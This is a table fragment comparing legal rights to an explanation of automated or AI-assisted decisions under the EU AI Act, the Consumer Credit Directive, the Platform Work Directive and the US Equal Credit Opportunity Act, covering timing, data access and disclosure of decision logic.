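| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person, on request; no practical effect before December 2027 on the Commission's view | ? Her own data, if they are among the main elements | Yes: the system's role | ? Main features, if the deployer relied on the output |
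| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender to consumer, on request; national rules due to apply from 20 November 2026 | ? Her own data, as part of explaining the assessment | Yes: effect on the decision; ? error rates, as "risks" | Yes: the logic of her assessment; ? the full calculation |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 9 and 11 | Platform to worker, partly without a request; national rules due by 2 December 2026 | Partly: categories, and the facts behind a decision | Yes: use of the system and types of decision | Yes: main parameters, their importance and influence; ? exact weights |
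| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender to applicant after a refusal, at once or on request; in force | No | No | Partly: principal reasons, without weights or direction |
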